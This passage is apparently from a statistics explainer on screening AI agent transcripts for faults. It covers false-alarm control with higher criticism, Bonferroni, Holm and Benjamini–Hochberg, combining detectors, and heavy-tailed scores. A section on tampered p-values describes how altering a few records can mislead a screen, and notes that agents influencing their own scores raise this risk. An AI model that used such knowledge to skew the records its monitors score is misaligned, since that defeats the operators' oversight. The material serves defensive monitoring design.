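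Whether the universal threshold is too strict depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose that 100 of the million transcripts are bad and that the fault shifts their scores by 4. The universal threshold catches about 10 of them and will probably raise no false alarms. A threshold of 3.72, which gives a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, catches about 61 of them but also flags about 100 ordinary transcripts. A team that can read 200 transcripts a day could read all 161 and find about 50 more bad ones than with the universal threshold. If a flag shuts an agent down automatically, the universal threshold may be the better choice.

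The universal threshold rises slowly as the log grows. Going from a million records to a hundred million raises it by 0.81, so a more sensitive score can make up for the difference. A score that shifts bad transcripts by 5 catches 14% of them among a hundred million records, while one that shifts them by 4 catches 10% among a million.

### Anomalies too weak to flag

Some faults affect many records but barely change any single score, so a screen using the universal threshold can miss them. If a malicious instruction on a popular website reached 1,000 of a million runs and made each about 20 tool calls longer, their scores would shift by 2 standard deviations. The screen would catch, on average, only about 0.5 of those 1,000 runs. The chance of at least one flag would be 47%, compared with 7% on a night with no bad runs.

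A lower threshold makes it easier to detect that some runs are bad. If all million runs were ordinary, about 337 would score above 3.4, with a standard deviation of about 18 from night to night. With the 1,000 bad runs among them, the expected number is 417, which is 4.4 standard deviations higher. A reviewer could be fairly confident that something is wrong, but could not tell from the scores which 81 of the 417 are bad.

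The statistician John Tukey suggested this kind of reasoning with a story, which Donoho and Jin (2014) retell in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*. A young scientist runs 250 independent tests, finds 11 of them significant at the 5% level, and is delighted. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed a significance test for the whole body of tests:

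√n × (share significant at 5% − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

A value of 2 or more would suggest real effects somewhere among the tests, but the young scientist's value is −0.4. Tukey called the idea higher criticism, after a school of Biblical scholarship.

Tukey's version uses a single significance level, and an operator doesn't know in advance which level will show the excess most clearly. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, therefore computed the same quantity at every level and took the largest. For a log screen, the procedure is:

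1. Compute the p-value of each of the n records.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, so that p(1) is the smallest and p(i) is the i-th smallest.
3. For each i up to n/2, compute √n × (i/n − p(i)) / √(p(i)(1 − p(i))). Here i/n is the share of records with p-values up to p(i), and p(i) is the share that chance would produce.
4. Take the largest of these values as the higher criticism statistic.

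The statistic is the largest of many values, so a value of 2 is no longer high. Donoho and Jin simulated 100,000 screens with no real effects to see how high it gets by chance. With 125,000 records, the basic statistic exceeds 4.75 in 5% of screens and 31.49 in 0.1%.

The second figure is so large because of the smallest p-value. When n × p(1) is small, the first term in the list is about 1/√(n × p(1)). In a screen of ordinary records, the chance that this term exceeds a large number h is about 1/h², so it passes 10 in about one screen in 100 and 31.6 in one in 1,000. One record with a very small p-value by chance can therefore dominate a statistic meant to measure an excess of small p-values across many records. The usual correction leaves out p-values of 1/n or less, which lowers the 5% limit to 3.30 and the 0.1% limit to 4.98. These limits hardly depend on n. With only 1,000 records, the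 5% limit is 3.17.

Donoho and Jin also simulated the website example, with a million scores, about one in a thousand of them shifted by 2. They ran 100 screens with the shifted scores and 100 without, and the two sets of higher criticism values were well separated. An operator who ran the test every night at the 5% level would still get a false alert about once every 20 nights. At the 0.1% level, the operator would get one about once every three years, but an excess of 4.4 standard deviations might not be enough to trigger an alert.

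### The detection boundary

How rare and how weak can anomalies be before no test can find them? The 2004 paper answers this for a simple model. A share ε of the records are anomalous, and their scores are Gaussian with the same spread as ordinary scores but a higher mean. All scores are independent. To see what happens as n grows, the model ties both the share and the shift to n:

ε = n^(−β)

shift = √(2r log n)

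A larger β means rarer anomalies and a larger r means stronger ones. With r = 1, the shift equals the universal threshold. In a log of a million records, β = 2/3 corresponds to 100 anomalies and β = 5/6 to 10.

The interesting values of β lie between 1/2 and 1. When β is below 1/2, anomalies are common enough to detect from the average score of the whole log. In the website example, β is exactly 1/2 and the average rises by 0.002, which is only two standard errors, so the average is already a weaker test than the count of scores above 3.4.

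For large n, higher criticism can detect the anomalies if

r > β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4

r > (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1

One can find this boundary by counting the records above a threshold of √(2q log n), for any q between r and 1, and ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. About n^(1−q) ordinary records pass the threshold, and this count has a standard deviation of about n^((1−q)/2). The number of anomalies that pass is about n^(1−β−(√q−√r)²). Dividing the number of anomalies by the standard deviation gives n to the power

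(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)²

If this exponent is positive for some q, the excess eventually becomes too large to be due to chance. When r is at most 1/4, the best choice is q = 4r, a threshold of twice the shift, which gives the condition r > β − 1/2. When r is above 1/4, the best choice is q = 1, which gives the second condition. Raising q above 1 doesn't help because almost no ordinary records score above the universal threshold.

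The 2004 paper shows that below the boundary every test fails as n grows, even one designed using the true values of ε and the shift. Above the boundary, higher criticism succeeds without requiring either value. A test based only on the largest score needs r > (1 − √(1 − β))² for every β, which is stricter than the boundary when β is below 3/4. Bonferroni and false discovery rate methods have the same disadvantage when operators use them to decide whether any anomalies exist.

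Identifying the anomalous records is harder than detecting their presence. At a threshold with β < q < r, most of the n^(1−β) anomalies pass, but only n^(1−q) ordinary records do, so nearly all flagged records are anomalies. Such a threshold exists only if r > β. When r is between the detection boundary and β, the operator can learn that the log contains anomalies but cannot flag most of them without also flagging many ordinary records.

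For a million records, the formulas correspond to these shifts:

| Anomalies in a million records | Smallest shift that higher criticism can detect | Smallest shift that the largest score can reveal | Smallest shift for a reliable list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

The table's detection figures are too optimistic for a real log because they hold in the limit of infinitely many records, and a million is far too few to approximate it. One hundred anomalies with a shift of 2.15, which are just detectable according to the table, raise the count above any threshold by at most 0.6 standard deviations, too little to notice. With a shift of 3, the excess reaches nearly four standard deviations, but at that shift the universal threshold would already flag about one of the hundred. At this scale, higher criticism has a clear advantage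 only when there are many hundreds of weak anomalies.

### Using higher criticism on logs

Higher criticism depends more than the universal threshold on knowing the null distribution accurately. If all million records are ordinary but the operator's estimate of the standard deviation is 2% too low, about 429 records will appear to score above 3.4, instead of the expected 337. That excess is 5.0 standard deviations, larger than the excess produced by the 1,000 bad runs. An error of 2% is typical when the operator estimates the standard deviation from about 1,250 records. The same error raises the expected number of false alarms at the universal threshold only from 0.073 to 0.13.

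A genetics example in Donoho and Jin's review suggests how much the choice of null distribution can matter. They compared two types of leukemia on 3,571 genes and obtained a higher criticism value of 6.1. Simulations with Gaussian scores gave a p-value of about 0.00005. When they instead recomputed the statistic on 1,000 shuffles of the real data, which removed any differences between the groups, the p-value was about 0.01, roughly 200 times larger. Both results point to real differences, but an operator with a nightly alarm would treat them very differently.

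Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, proved that higher criticism reaches the best possible detection boundary for a broad class of distributions, not just the Gaussian, as long as the p-values come from the correct null. Arias-Castro (2018), in *Detection of Sparse Mixtures*, reports that it falls short of this boundary when the tails follow a power law. Correlation between scores also changes the calculation, although Hall and Jin (2010), in *Innovated Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Signals in Correlated Noise*, found that a modified version can take advantage of it.

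After a high result, the operator can reasonably start by reading the records above the threshold where the statistic peaks. In the website example, that threshold is near 3.4, and about one in five of the 417 records above it is bad, compared with one in 1,000 in the whole log. An operator who read a few dozen of them would probably find several runs with the same malicious instruction, and could then find the rest with a text search. Donoho and Jin similarly use the peak to choose which genes a diagnostic program should consider. They accept many irrelevant genes to keep the weak but useful ones, so this way of choosing a threshold does not limit the share of false alarms.

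Higher criticism can also combine p-values for individual words or commands instead of whole transcripts. Donoho and Kipnis (2022), in "Higher criticism to compare two large frequency tables", apply the method to word counts to tell authors apart. An author may use a few words slightly more often than other authors do, and nobody knows beforehand which words. The program computes a p-value for the difference in each word's frequency and combines the p-values with higher criticism. An operator could compare shell command counts in this week's logs with last week's in the same way. If a new model version had begun to use 30 out of 2,000 commands a little more often, the comparison might reveal the change even if every transcript looked normal.

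## Bonferroni and false discovery rate thresholds

The two most widely used rules let the operator set the error rate, which the universal threshold does not. Bonferroni's rule limits the family-wise error rate, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate (FDR). Both use p-values, so they apply to any score whose null distribution the operator knows.

### Bonferroni's rule

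A screen of n records can keep the family-wise error rate at or below α by flagging every record whose p-value is at most α/n. With a million records and α = 5%, the limit is 1 in 20 million, or a threshold of 5.33 standard deviations for Gaussian scores.

The rule rests on the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. The sum can be too large, because it counts an outcome with two false alarms twice, but it can't be too small. If n₀ of the n records are ordinary, each has a probability of at most α/n of raising a false alarm, so

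P(at least one false alarm) ≤ n₀ × α/n ≤ α

This argument doesn't require independent records. When the records are independent, the rule is only slightly stricter than necessary. The true chance of a false alarm among a million independent ordinary records is 4.9% instead of 5%, and a threshold calculated for exactly 5% would be 5.32 instead of 5.33. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that a single threshold set from a large collection of logged records can't do much better than the union bound either. But strong correlation between records can make the rule much stricter than necessary.

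The Bonferroni threshold of 5.33 is close to the universal threshold of 5.26 because the universal threshold is in effect a Bonferroni rule with the family-wise error rate, α, set to 7.3%. With Bonferroni, the operator can choose a different α, such as 1%, which requires a threshold of 5.61, or 20%, which requires 5.07.

An example with a million independent transcripts, 100 of them bad, shows how the rules compare. The scores are Gaussian, and each bad transcript contains a fault that raises its score by 5 standard deviations, or 50 calls in the earlier tool-call example. The Bonferroni threshold at 5% catches about 37 of the 100 bad transcripts, and the universal threshold catches about 40. Each will probably raise no false alarms. An operator who relaxes Bonferroni to accept a 20% chance of a false alarm still catches only about 47.

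### Holm's refinement

Bonferroni's rule divides α by the number of all records, although only ordinary records can raise false alarms. Dividing by the number of ordinary records would be enough, but the operator doesn't know that number. In 1979 the statistician Sture Holm published a way to recover part of the difference:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/n, the next with α/(n − 1), the one after that with α/(n − 2), and so on.
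3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit, and flag all the records before it.

Suppose the operator of a public leaderboard tests ten entries for cheating, and the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.0052, 0.0058, 0.023 and 0.024. At the 5% level, Bonferroni's method flags one entry, because its limit is 0.005. Holm's method flags three, because its limits for the next two entries are 0.0056 and 0.0063. It stops at the fourth entry, where the p-value of 0.023 is above the limit of 0.0071.

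Holm's method has the same guarantee as Bonferroni's. Suppose it raises a false alarm, and consider the first ordinary record that it flags. Every record flagged before that one was anomalous, so all n₀ ordinary records were still on the list, and the limit at that point was at most α/n₀. A false alarm therefore requires some ordinary record to have a p-value of α/n₀ or less. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most n₀ × α/n₀ = α. As with Bonferroni's method, the p-values don't have to be independent. Holm's method also never flags fewer records than Bonferroni's, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni's.

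In a large log, however, Holm's method is practically identical to Bonferroni. After flagging 37 of a million transcripts, Holm's method divides α by 999,963 instead of 1,000,000. In the example, this catches one extra bad transcript about every 4,000 screens.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The operator has to accept some false alarms to catch many more bad transcripts. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that this is often reasonable. One of their examples was screening chemicals as potential drugs, where researchers want as many candidates as possible but too many false leads would burden the next round of tests. Reviewers of agent logs are in a similar position, since a flag leads to a closer look rather than a final verdict.

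With n records and a limit q on the FDR, the procedure is:

1. Compute the p-value of each record.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, so that p(i) is the i-th smallest.
3. Give the i-th smallest p-value the limit i × q/n.
4. Find the largest i for which p(i) is at or below its limit, and call it k.
5. Flag the k records with the smallest p-values. If no p-value is within its limit, flag nothing.

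These are the limits for the six smallest p-values on the leaderboard, with α and q both set to 5%:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0058 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

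The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags five entries. It flags the fourth, even though its p-value of 0.023 is above its limit of 0.020, because the fifth p-value is within its own limit. A program that checks the p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first one above its limit would miss the fourth and fifth entries.

According to *Asymptotic Results on Adaptive False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedures* (2010), Eklund used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure in the early 1960s for a different multiple-testing problem. Benjamini and Hochberg later defined the FDR and proved that the procedure limits it.

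Their paper also describes the procedure as a choice of cutoff, which is easier to apply to a log. If the operator flags every record with a p-value of t or less, the expected number of false alarms is at most n × t. Dividing n × t by the number of records flagged gives a cautious estimate of the share of flags that are false alarms. The procedure chooses the cutoff that flags the most records while keeping this estimate at or below q.

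In the million transcripts, a score threshold of 5 would produce about 0.3 false alarms among about 50 flagged transcripts, an estimated false share of 0.6%. A threshold of 4.5 would produce 3.4 false alarms among 73 flags, or 4.7%. The estimated share reaches 10% at a threshold of about 4.30 and 27% at 4.0. With a 10% limit, the procedure sets the threshold near 4.30, catching about 76 of the 100 bad transcripts and raising about 8 false alarms.

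| Rule | Threshold | Bad transcripts caught, out of 100 | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni or Holm, family-wise error rate of 5% | 5.33 | 37 | 0.05 |
| Universal threshold | 5.26 | 40 | 0.07 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, FDR of 1% | 4.87 | 55 | 0.6 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, FDR of 10% | 4.30 | 76 | 8.4 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, FDR of 20% | 4.10 | 82 | 20 |
| Fixed false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 90 | 100 |

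Switching from Bonferroni to an FDR limit of 10% doubles the number of bad transcripts caught and adds about eight false alarms. Raising the limit from 10% to 20% catches only 6 more bad transcripts and adds 12 more false alarms.

Unlike Bonferroni's threshold, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold depends on how many bad records the log contains. With 1,000 bad transcripts instead of 100, it would fall to about 3.72, catching 900 of them with 100 false alarms. With 10, it would rise to about 4.85 and catch about half. The operator doesn't need to know the base rate in advance, which is useful because it is usually unknown.

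Benjamini and Hochberg compared the methods on simulated data with at most 64 tests, and the advantage of their procedure grew with the number of tests and the number of real effects. They also applied it to 15 outcomes from a trial of two treatments for heart attacks. At the 5% level, three differences between the treatments were significant under Bonferroni's rule, and the new procedure added a fourth, a reduction in deaths with a p-value of 0.0095.

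### Why the procedure limits the FDR

The procedure chooses its threshold after looking at the data, so it isn't obvious that any guarantee should hold. Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, gives a short proof for independent records. It follows a single ordinary record through the procedure:

1. Replace the record's p-value with 0, run the procedure, and call the number of flags r. This number depends only on the other records.
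2. Put the real p-value back. The procedure flags the record exactly when this p-value is at most rq/n, and in that case the total number of flags is still r. The total doesn't change because the record was already within the final limit, and lowering its p-value further makes no difference to the count.
3. The record is ordinary and independent of the others, so its p-value falls at or below rq/n with probability rq/n.
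4. If the procedure flags the record, it is one false alarm among r flags and adds 1/r to the false share. Its expected contribution is therefore (rq/n) × (1/r) = q/n.

The number r cancels. When the procedure flags many records, each ordinary record is more likely to be among them, but each false alarm then makes up a smaller part of the total. Adding the contributions of all n₀ ordinary records gives

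FDR = q × n₀/n

which is at most q. In the example, 999,900 of the million transcripts are ordinary and the FDR is 9.999%. If half of the records were anomalous, a limit of 10% would give an actual FDR of 5%, so the procedure would be stricter than it had to be.

The formula doesn't include the scores of the anomalous records. Those scores can follow any distribution and can depend on one another, as long as the ordinary records' scores are independent of each other and of the anomalous ones. If 100 agents read the same malicious web page and went wrong in the same way, that similarity alone would not invalidate the limit. The limit also holds for certain kinds of positive correlation among ordinary records.

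### Single screens and screens with nothing to find

The FDR is only an average. In the example, the number of false alarms has a mean of 8.4 and a standard deviation of about 3 across screens. The false discovery proportion, the share of flags in a given screen that are false, is often as low as 6% or as high as 14%, and sometimes higher. An operator who needs assurance about one particular list of flags needs a bound on this proportion instead.

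When the log contains no anomalies, the procedure with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate flags nothing in 90% of screens and raises false alarms in the other 10%. In about four out of five of those cases it flags just one record, which takes reviewers little time to check. False alarms do more harm if each flag shuts down an agent.

Benjamini and Hochberg point out that no useful procedure can limit the average false share over only the screens that flag something, because when there is nothing to find, every flag is false and that average is always 100%. This matters because reviewers see only those screens. Suppose an operator screens a million transcripts every night, and that 10 nights out of 100 have 100 bad transcripts while the other 90 have none. With a 10% limit, the procedure raises false alarms on about 9 of the 90 clean nights. Reviewers then see flags on 19 nights, and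 the average false share over those nights is about 53%. Over all 100 nights, counting a night without flags as zero, the average is 10%.

### Choosing among the flags

The limit applies to the whole list of flags, not to any part of it. As Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, explains, traditional procedures leave the user limited freedom to explore other groups of findings afterwards with the same data. (Some newer methods do give bounds for every possible subset.)

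Most of the false alarms in the example are just above the threshold. About 12 of the 84 flagged transcripts score between 4.30 and 4.50, and about 5 of those 12 are ordinary. About 50 bad transcripts score above 5, and in most screens no ordinary ones do. A reviewer who starts with the lowest-scoring flags will find that more than 40% of the first dozen are false alarms, while one who starts with the highest will find hardly any in the first few dozen.

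Selecting flags by subject can be even more misleading. Suppose half of the million transcripts come from a new model and half from an old one, and all 100 bad transcripts come from the old model. About four of the new model's transcripts will still be flagged, all of them falsely. An operator who reports these four as probable failures of the new model because "only 10% of our flags are false" will be wrong about all of them. Running the procedure separately on each model's transcripts would limit the FDR for each model.

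Harmless faults can also increase the number of false alarms the procedure allows. Suppose a network outage leaves another 1,000 transcripts with very high scores. The procedure counts them as true discoveries and lowers its threshold from 4.30 to about 3.67. The screen now catches about 91 of the 100 bad transcripts but raises about 121 false alarms instead of 8. The overall false share is still 10%, but once reviewers set aside the outage transcripts, 57% of the remaining flags are false. Operators should therefore remove known faults before running the procedure. Bonferroni's threshold would not have changed, since it depends only on the number of records.

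### Tampered p-values

Someone who wants to mislead a screen could exploit the same dependence between records. Altering one record under Benjamini–Hochberg can change not only whether that record is flagged, as it can under Bonferroni's rule, but also the threshold for all the others.

Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, studied how much damage an adversary could do by altering a few p-values before the procedure runs. The damage is greater when real anomalies look nearly ordinary, because the procedure then usually flags little or nothing, and a few induced false alarms can make up most of the list. In simulations with 1,000 tests, 100 real anomalies and a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, altering one p-value raised the average share of false alarms on the list to 75% when the anomalies were shifted by 1 standard deviation, but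 only to 14% when they were shifted by 2.

Another test used card payments, with 100 frauds among 1,000 transactions. Without tampering, the average share of flagged transactions that were false alarms was about 9%. Altering one p-value raised it to 10%, and altering 20 raised it to 31%.

The adversary in these tests knew which records were anomalous, though Chen and colleagues argue that an adversary without this knowledge would do nearly as well when most records are ordinary. In the running example, the procedure flags about 84 strongly shifted transcripts, so a few altered records would have little effect. The risk is greater in screens that usually flag nothing, especially if the agents under review can influence the text or counts used to score them. An operator of such a screen may prefer a fixed threshold.

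### Many detectors on one record

So far each record has had one score, but a log screen may use separate detectors for loops, unusual tool orders, suspicious text and other signs of trouble. If it flags a record whenever any detector fires, the false alarms add up. With 23 independent detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of ordinary records flagged is

1 − 0.99^23 = 20.6%

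The union bound limits the combined false alarm rate to at most 23%, however the detectors are related. If all 23 always fired on the same ordinary records, the rate would be 1%. Real detectors usually have a rate between these two, which the operator can find only by measuring it.

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) addressed the problem that journals must detect text from many language models at once. They took 4,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT existed, had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite them, and trained one detector for each version. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. When any one of the 23 detectors was enough to flag an abstract, the screen flagged 11.9% of held-out human-written abstracts.

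The 11.9% false alarm rate is a little over half of the 20.6% expected from independent detectors, because the detectors flagged some of the same human abstracts. It is about the rate 13 independent detectors would have produced, and still far above 1%. If 100 out of 1,000 submitted abstracts were AI rewrites, a screen with an 11.9% false alarm rate would flag about 107 human-written ones, more than the number of rewrites.

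The false alarm rate can grow without anyone deciding to accept a higher one. Nakajima and Mizuno added detectors in the order in which the models came out, and the share of human abstracts flagged rose from 1.4% with one detector to 11.9% with all 23. There was a good reason to add each one. Without a detector for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from August 2026, the other 22 missed 17.8% of its rewrites, and adding one reduced that to 1.4%.

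One remedy is Bonferroni's rule, which gives each of the 23 detectors a false-positive rate of 1%/23, or about 0.043%. This keeps the combined rate within 1% however the detectors overlap. The operator can also divide the 1% unevenly and give more of it to the detectors that matter most. Either way, the rule is too strict when detectors often agree.

The study used another remedy, which takes the overlap into account by calibrating the 23 detectors as one screen:

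1. Convert each detector's score into a percentile among its own scores on human-written abstracts.
2. Give each abstract the highest of its 23 percentiles as its combined score.
3. Set the threshold so that 1% of the human-written abstracts used for calibration have a higher combined score.

With this method, the screen flagged 1.1% of new human-written abstracts. It still caught 99.3% of rewrites by the typical model version, but it missed 16.4% of those by Muse-Glimmer. A single detector trained on rewrites from all 23 versions flagged 0.8% of human-written abstracts and missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. These figures are for scientific abstracts, and detectors of agent misconduct may overlap more or less than these detectors did.

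The same corrections reduce what a log screen can catch. If the operator in the earlier example, with 100 bad transcripts in a million, adds 22 detectors that don't respond to this fault, Bonferroni's rule must cover 23 million p-values. Its threshold then rises from 5.33 to 5.87, and it catches about 19 bad transcripts instead of 37.

For Benjamini–Hochberg, the operator can take the smallest of each transcript's 23 p-values, multiply it by 23, and run the procedure on the million results. At a 10% limit, this catches about 48 bad transcripts instead of 76. Each extra detector raises the multiplier, so it is worth including only if it finds enough new faults to make up for those missed at the stricter threshold. Running the procedure directly on all 23 million p-values would limit the false share among detector alarms rather than among flagged transcripts. A single bad transcript that set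 off ten detectors would then count as ten discoveries and allow more false alarms elsewhere.

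## Heavy tails and other non-Gaussian scores

Bonferroni's rule and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure both need correct p-values, and the examples so far have mostly used the Gaussian curve to calculate them. Scores from agent logs often don't follow that curve. Run lengths, costs and waiting times have a long tail of high values, counts are whole numbers, and some scores have a hard limit. A score has a heavy tail when extreme values are much more common than under a Gaussian with the same spread. At the thresholds needed to screen a million records, the shape of the tail can change the number of false alarms by a factor of more than ten thousand.

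### How agent scores are distributed

The best public measurements come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which released the logs of 4,265 coding sessions that 43 developers ran with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

| Quantity | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per session | 25 | 101 | 176 | 1,438 |
| Cost per session | $0.61 | $9.70 | $13.40 | $178 |
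| Duration of one tool call | 0.3 s | 18 s | 14 s | 3.6 min |
| Stored context reread per step, Codex | 115,584 tokens | 116,623 tokens | 201,600 tokens | 231,040 tokens |

In a Gaussian distribution, the 99th percentile is about 1.8 times as far from the median as the 90th. This ratio is 9.4 for tool calls per session, but only 1.3 for the context that Codex rereads. The context has a short tail because Codex summarises the conversation when it nears the model's limit.

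If a run has the same chance of ending at every step, run lengths have an exponential tail. With a chance of 1 in 40, for example, the share of runs longer than L steps is about e^(−L/40). The number of retries also has an exponential tail when each attempt has the same chance of failing. Rarity scores tend to be exponential too. If a program turns a p-value p into the score −log(p), an ordinary record exceeds s with probability e^(−s). Real tasks differ in how soon they end, and a mixture of short and long tasks has a heavier tail than an exponential with the same mean.

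Some influences multiply instead of adding. A large codebase makes every search, test and repair longer, so the differences between runs grow as the runs get longer. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found this pattern in coding agents, whose token use varied more from run to run on problems that took more tokens. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) attributes the variation between repeated runs to occasional resource-intensive branches, which arise from random sampling, exploration and repair. When many independent factors multiply, the logarithm of their product is roughly Gaussian, so the product is roughly log-normal. A log-normal distribution with the same median and mean as the tool-call counts in TraceLab has a 25th percentile of 8, a 90th of 213 and a 99th of 1,226. The real values are 8, 176 and 1,438, so the match is decent but not exact.

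Some sets of agent logs have a narrower spread. *IdeaTrail* (2026) contains 1,170 logs of agents developing research ideas. Of these, 98.5% are longer than 64,000 tokens but only 2.3% are longer than 192,000. Studies of repeated runs of one task also differ. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which two identical runs differed 30-fold in tokens, while its own repeated runs had a spread of only 1.34-fold. An operator therefore has to examine the scores for the particular agent and task.

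### False alarms in a million records

Suppose an operator applies the universal threshold of 5.26 to a million ordinary records without checking the shape of the distribution.

| Distribution of ordinary scores | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.07 |
| Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 | 530 |
| Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, not rescaled | 1,650 |
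| Exponential, standardised by its mean and standard deviation | 1,920 |
| Log-normal matched to TraceLab's tool calls, standardised in the same way | 3,740 |

Student's t distribution is symmetric and bell-shaped, with tails that follow a power law. With 5 degrees of freedom, doubling a high threshold cuts the number of scores above it by a factor of about 32, however high the threshold already is. An exponential score with mean 1 also has a standard deviation of 1, so a z-score of 5.26 corresponds to a raw score of 6.26, and the probability of exceeding it is e^(−6.26), or about 0.0019.

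If the mean and standard deviation are correct, Cantelli's inequality limits the false alarm rate for any distribution: at most 1/(1 + t²) of the values can lie more than t standard deviations above the mean. At a threshold of 5.26, that still allows up to about 35,000 false alarms in a million records, so the limit does little to help reviewers.

Heavy tails affect the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure more than a fixed threshold, because the procedure treats the excess of small p-values as real discoveries. Suppose we calculate p-values from the Gaussian curve for a million ordinary records whose scores follow the rescaled t distribution. With a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, the procedure lowers its threshold to about 3.4 and flags about 3,600 records, all of them false alarms.

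### A Gaussian centre with a different tail

A histogram will not necessarily warn the operator. Here is how many scores in a million lie above each point when both distributions have a standard deviation of 1:

| Standard deviations above the mean | Gaussian | Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158,655 | 126,585 |
| 2 | 22,750 | 24,657 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 5,862 |
| 4 | 32 | 1,786 |
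| 5.26 | 0.07 | 530 |

The two columns are within 10% of each other at 2 standard deviations and differ by a factor of about 7,000 at 5.26. In a sample of 200 records, the expected number of scores above 2 standard deviations is 4.6 under the Gaussian and 4.9 under the t distribution, which is too small a difference for any test to detect. The Gaussian assumption often does little harm in a single test because the conventional 5% significance level uses this part of the curve. It often does a great deal of harm in a large screen, which uses a threshold much further into the tail.

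The centre and the tail can also differ because ordinary runs and very long runs may have different causes. The length of an ordinary run is the sum of many small delays and detours, which tends to produce a bell shape. The longest runs may instead come from problems such as a slow test suite or a server that kept timing out, and the middle of the distribution contains no information about how often those problems occur.

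### Averages over many steps

By the central limit theorem, an average of many independent steps is approximately Gaussian, but the approximation needs the most steps to become accurate in the far tail. If each step has an exponential score, screening single steps at 5.26 standard deviations above the mean raises about 1,920 false alarms per million. Averaging 100 steps per record reduces this to 2.4 per million, and averaging 1,000 reduces it to 0.29, which is still four times as many as the Gaussian curve predicts.

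In *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests can normal, Student's t or bootstrap calibration be applied?*, Fan, Hall and Yao studied N tests, each based on the average of n independent measurements divided by its estimated standard error. For skewed measurements, thresholds from the normal curve give the right family-wise error rate only if log N grows more slowly than n^(1/3). With a million tests, log N is 13.8 and its cube is about 2,600, so as a rough guide each record would need well over 2,600 steps. Most agent runs are much shorter, and their steps are not independent.

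Fan and colleagues found that a bootstrap does better. It repeatedly resamples each record's own measurements to estimate how their average varies. With N records and n measurements per record, it remains accurate as long as log N grows more slowly than n^(1/2). For a million records, log N is about 13.8, so n should be large compared with 13.8 squared, which is only about 190. But their proof for the bootstrap requires bounded measurements, and the duration of a tool call has no obvious bound.

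Averaging helps even less when scores have power-law tails, because one extreme step can push the average of a whole run over the threshold. The operator may get better results by capping each step's contribution before averaging, for example by counting every tool call longer than ten minutes as ten minutes. This works only if the cap doesn't hide the fault that the screen is meant to find.

### Transforming the score

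If ordinary scores are log-normal, the operator can take logarithms and use the Gaussian thresholds after all:

z = (log x − μ) / s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms. For the log-normal curve matched to TraceLab, s is 1.67 and the universal threshold corresponds to about 165,000 tool calls, more than 100 times the 99th percentile. The false alarms disappear, but so does most of the screen's power. An agent stuck in a loop for 20,000 calls would pass. When ordinary sessions vary this much, length alone is a weak sign of trouble, and comparing runs only within their own task type may help more than any transformation.

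The threshold also depends on which part of the distribution the operator uses to estimate s. In TraceLab, the distance from the median to the 90th percentile gives an s of 1.52 and a threshold of about 75,000 calls. The distance from the median to the 99th percentile gives an s of 1.74 and a threshold of about 237,000 calls, roughly three times as high, because converting back to calls magnifies a small misfit on the logarithmic scale.

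A transformation can also be too strong. The logarithm of an exponential score has a long left tail, which inflates its standard deviation. With the universal threshold, the screen would flag a record only if its raw score were about 475 times the average, which has effectively zero probability. The cube root suits exponential scores much better. With it, the same threshold corresponds to 17.6 times the average and gives 0.024 expected false alarms per million records, reasonably close to the intended 0.07.

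A program can learn the transformation from data instead. *U-Flow* (2022) trains a neural network to turn features of ordinary images into Gaussian noise and then sets its threshold from the Gaussian formula. On 467 test images without labelled anomalies, it flagged six, four of which contained real anomalies that nobody had labelled. Two false alarms is a good result, but 467 images are too few to confirm a false-positive rate of one in a million. Like a logarithm, a learned transformation fits the bulk of the data best and the far tail worst.

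### Thresholds matched to the tail

An operator who knows the shape of the null distribution does not have to transform anything. It is enough to find the point t at which the tail probability equals α/n, as in Bonferroni's rule. For a unit exponential score the tail probability is e^(−t), so

t = log n + log(1/α)

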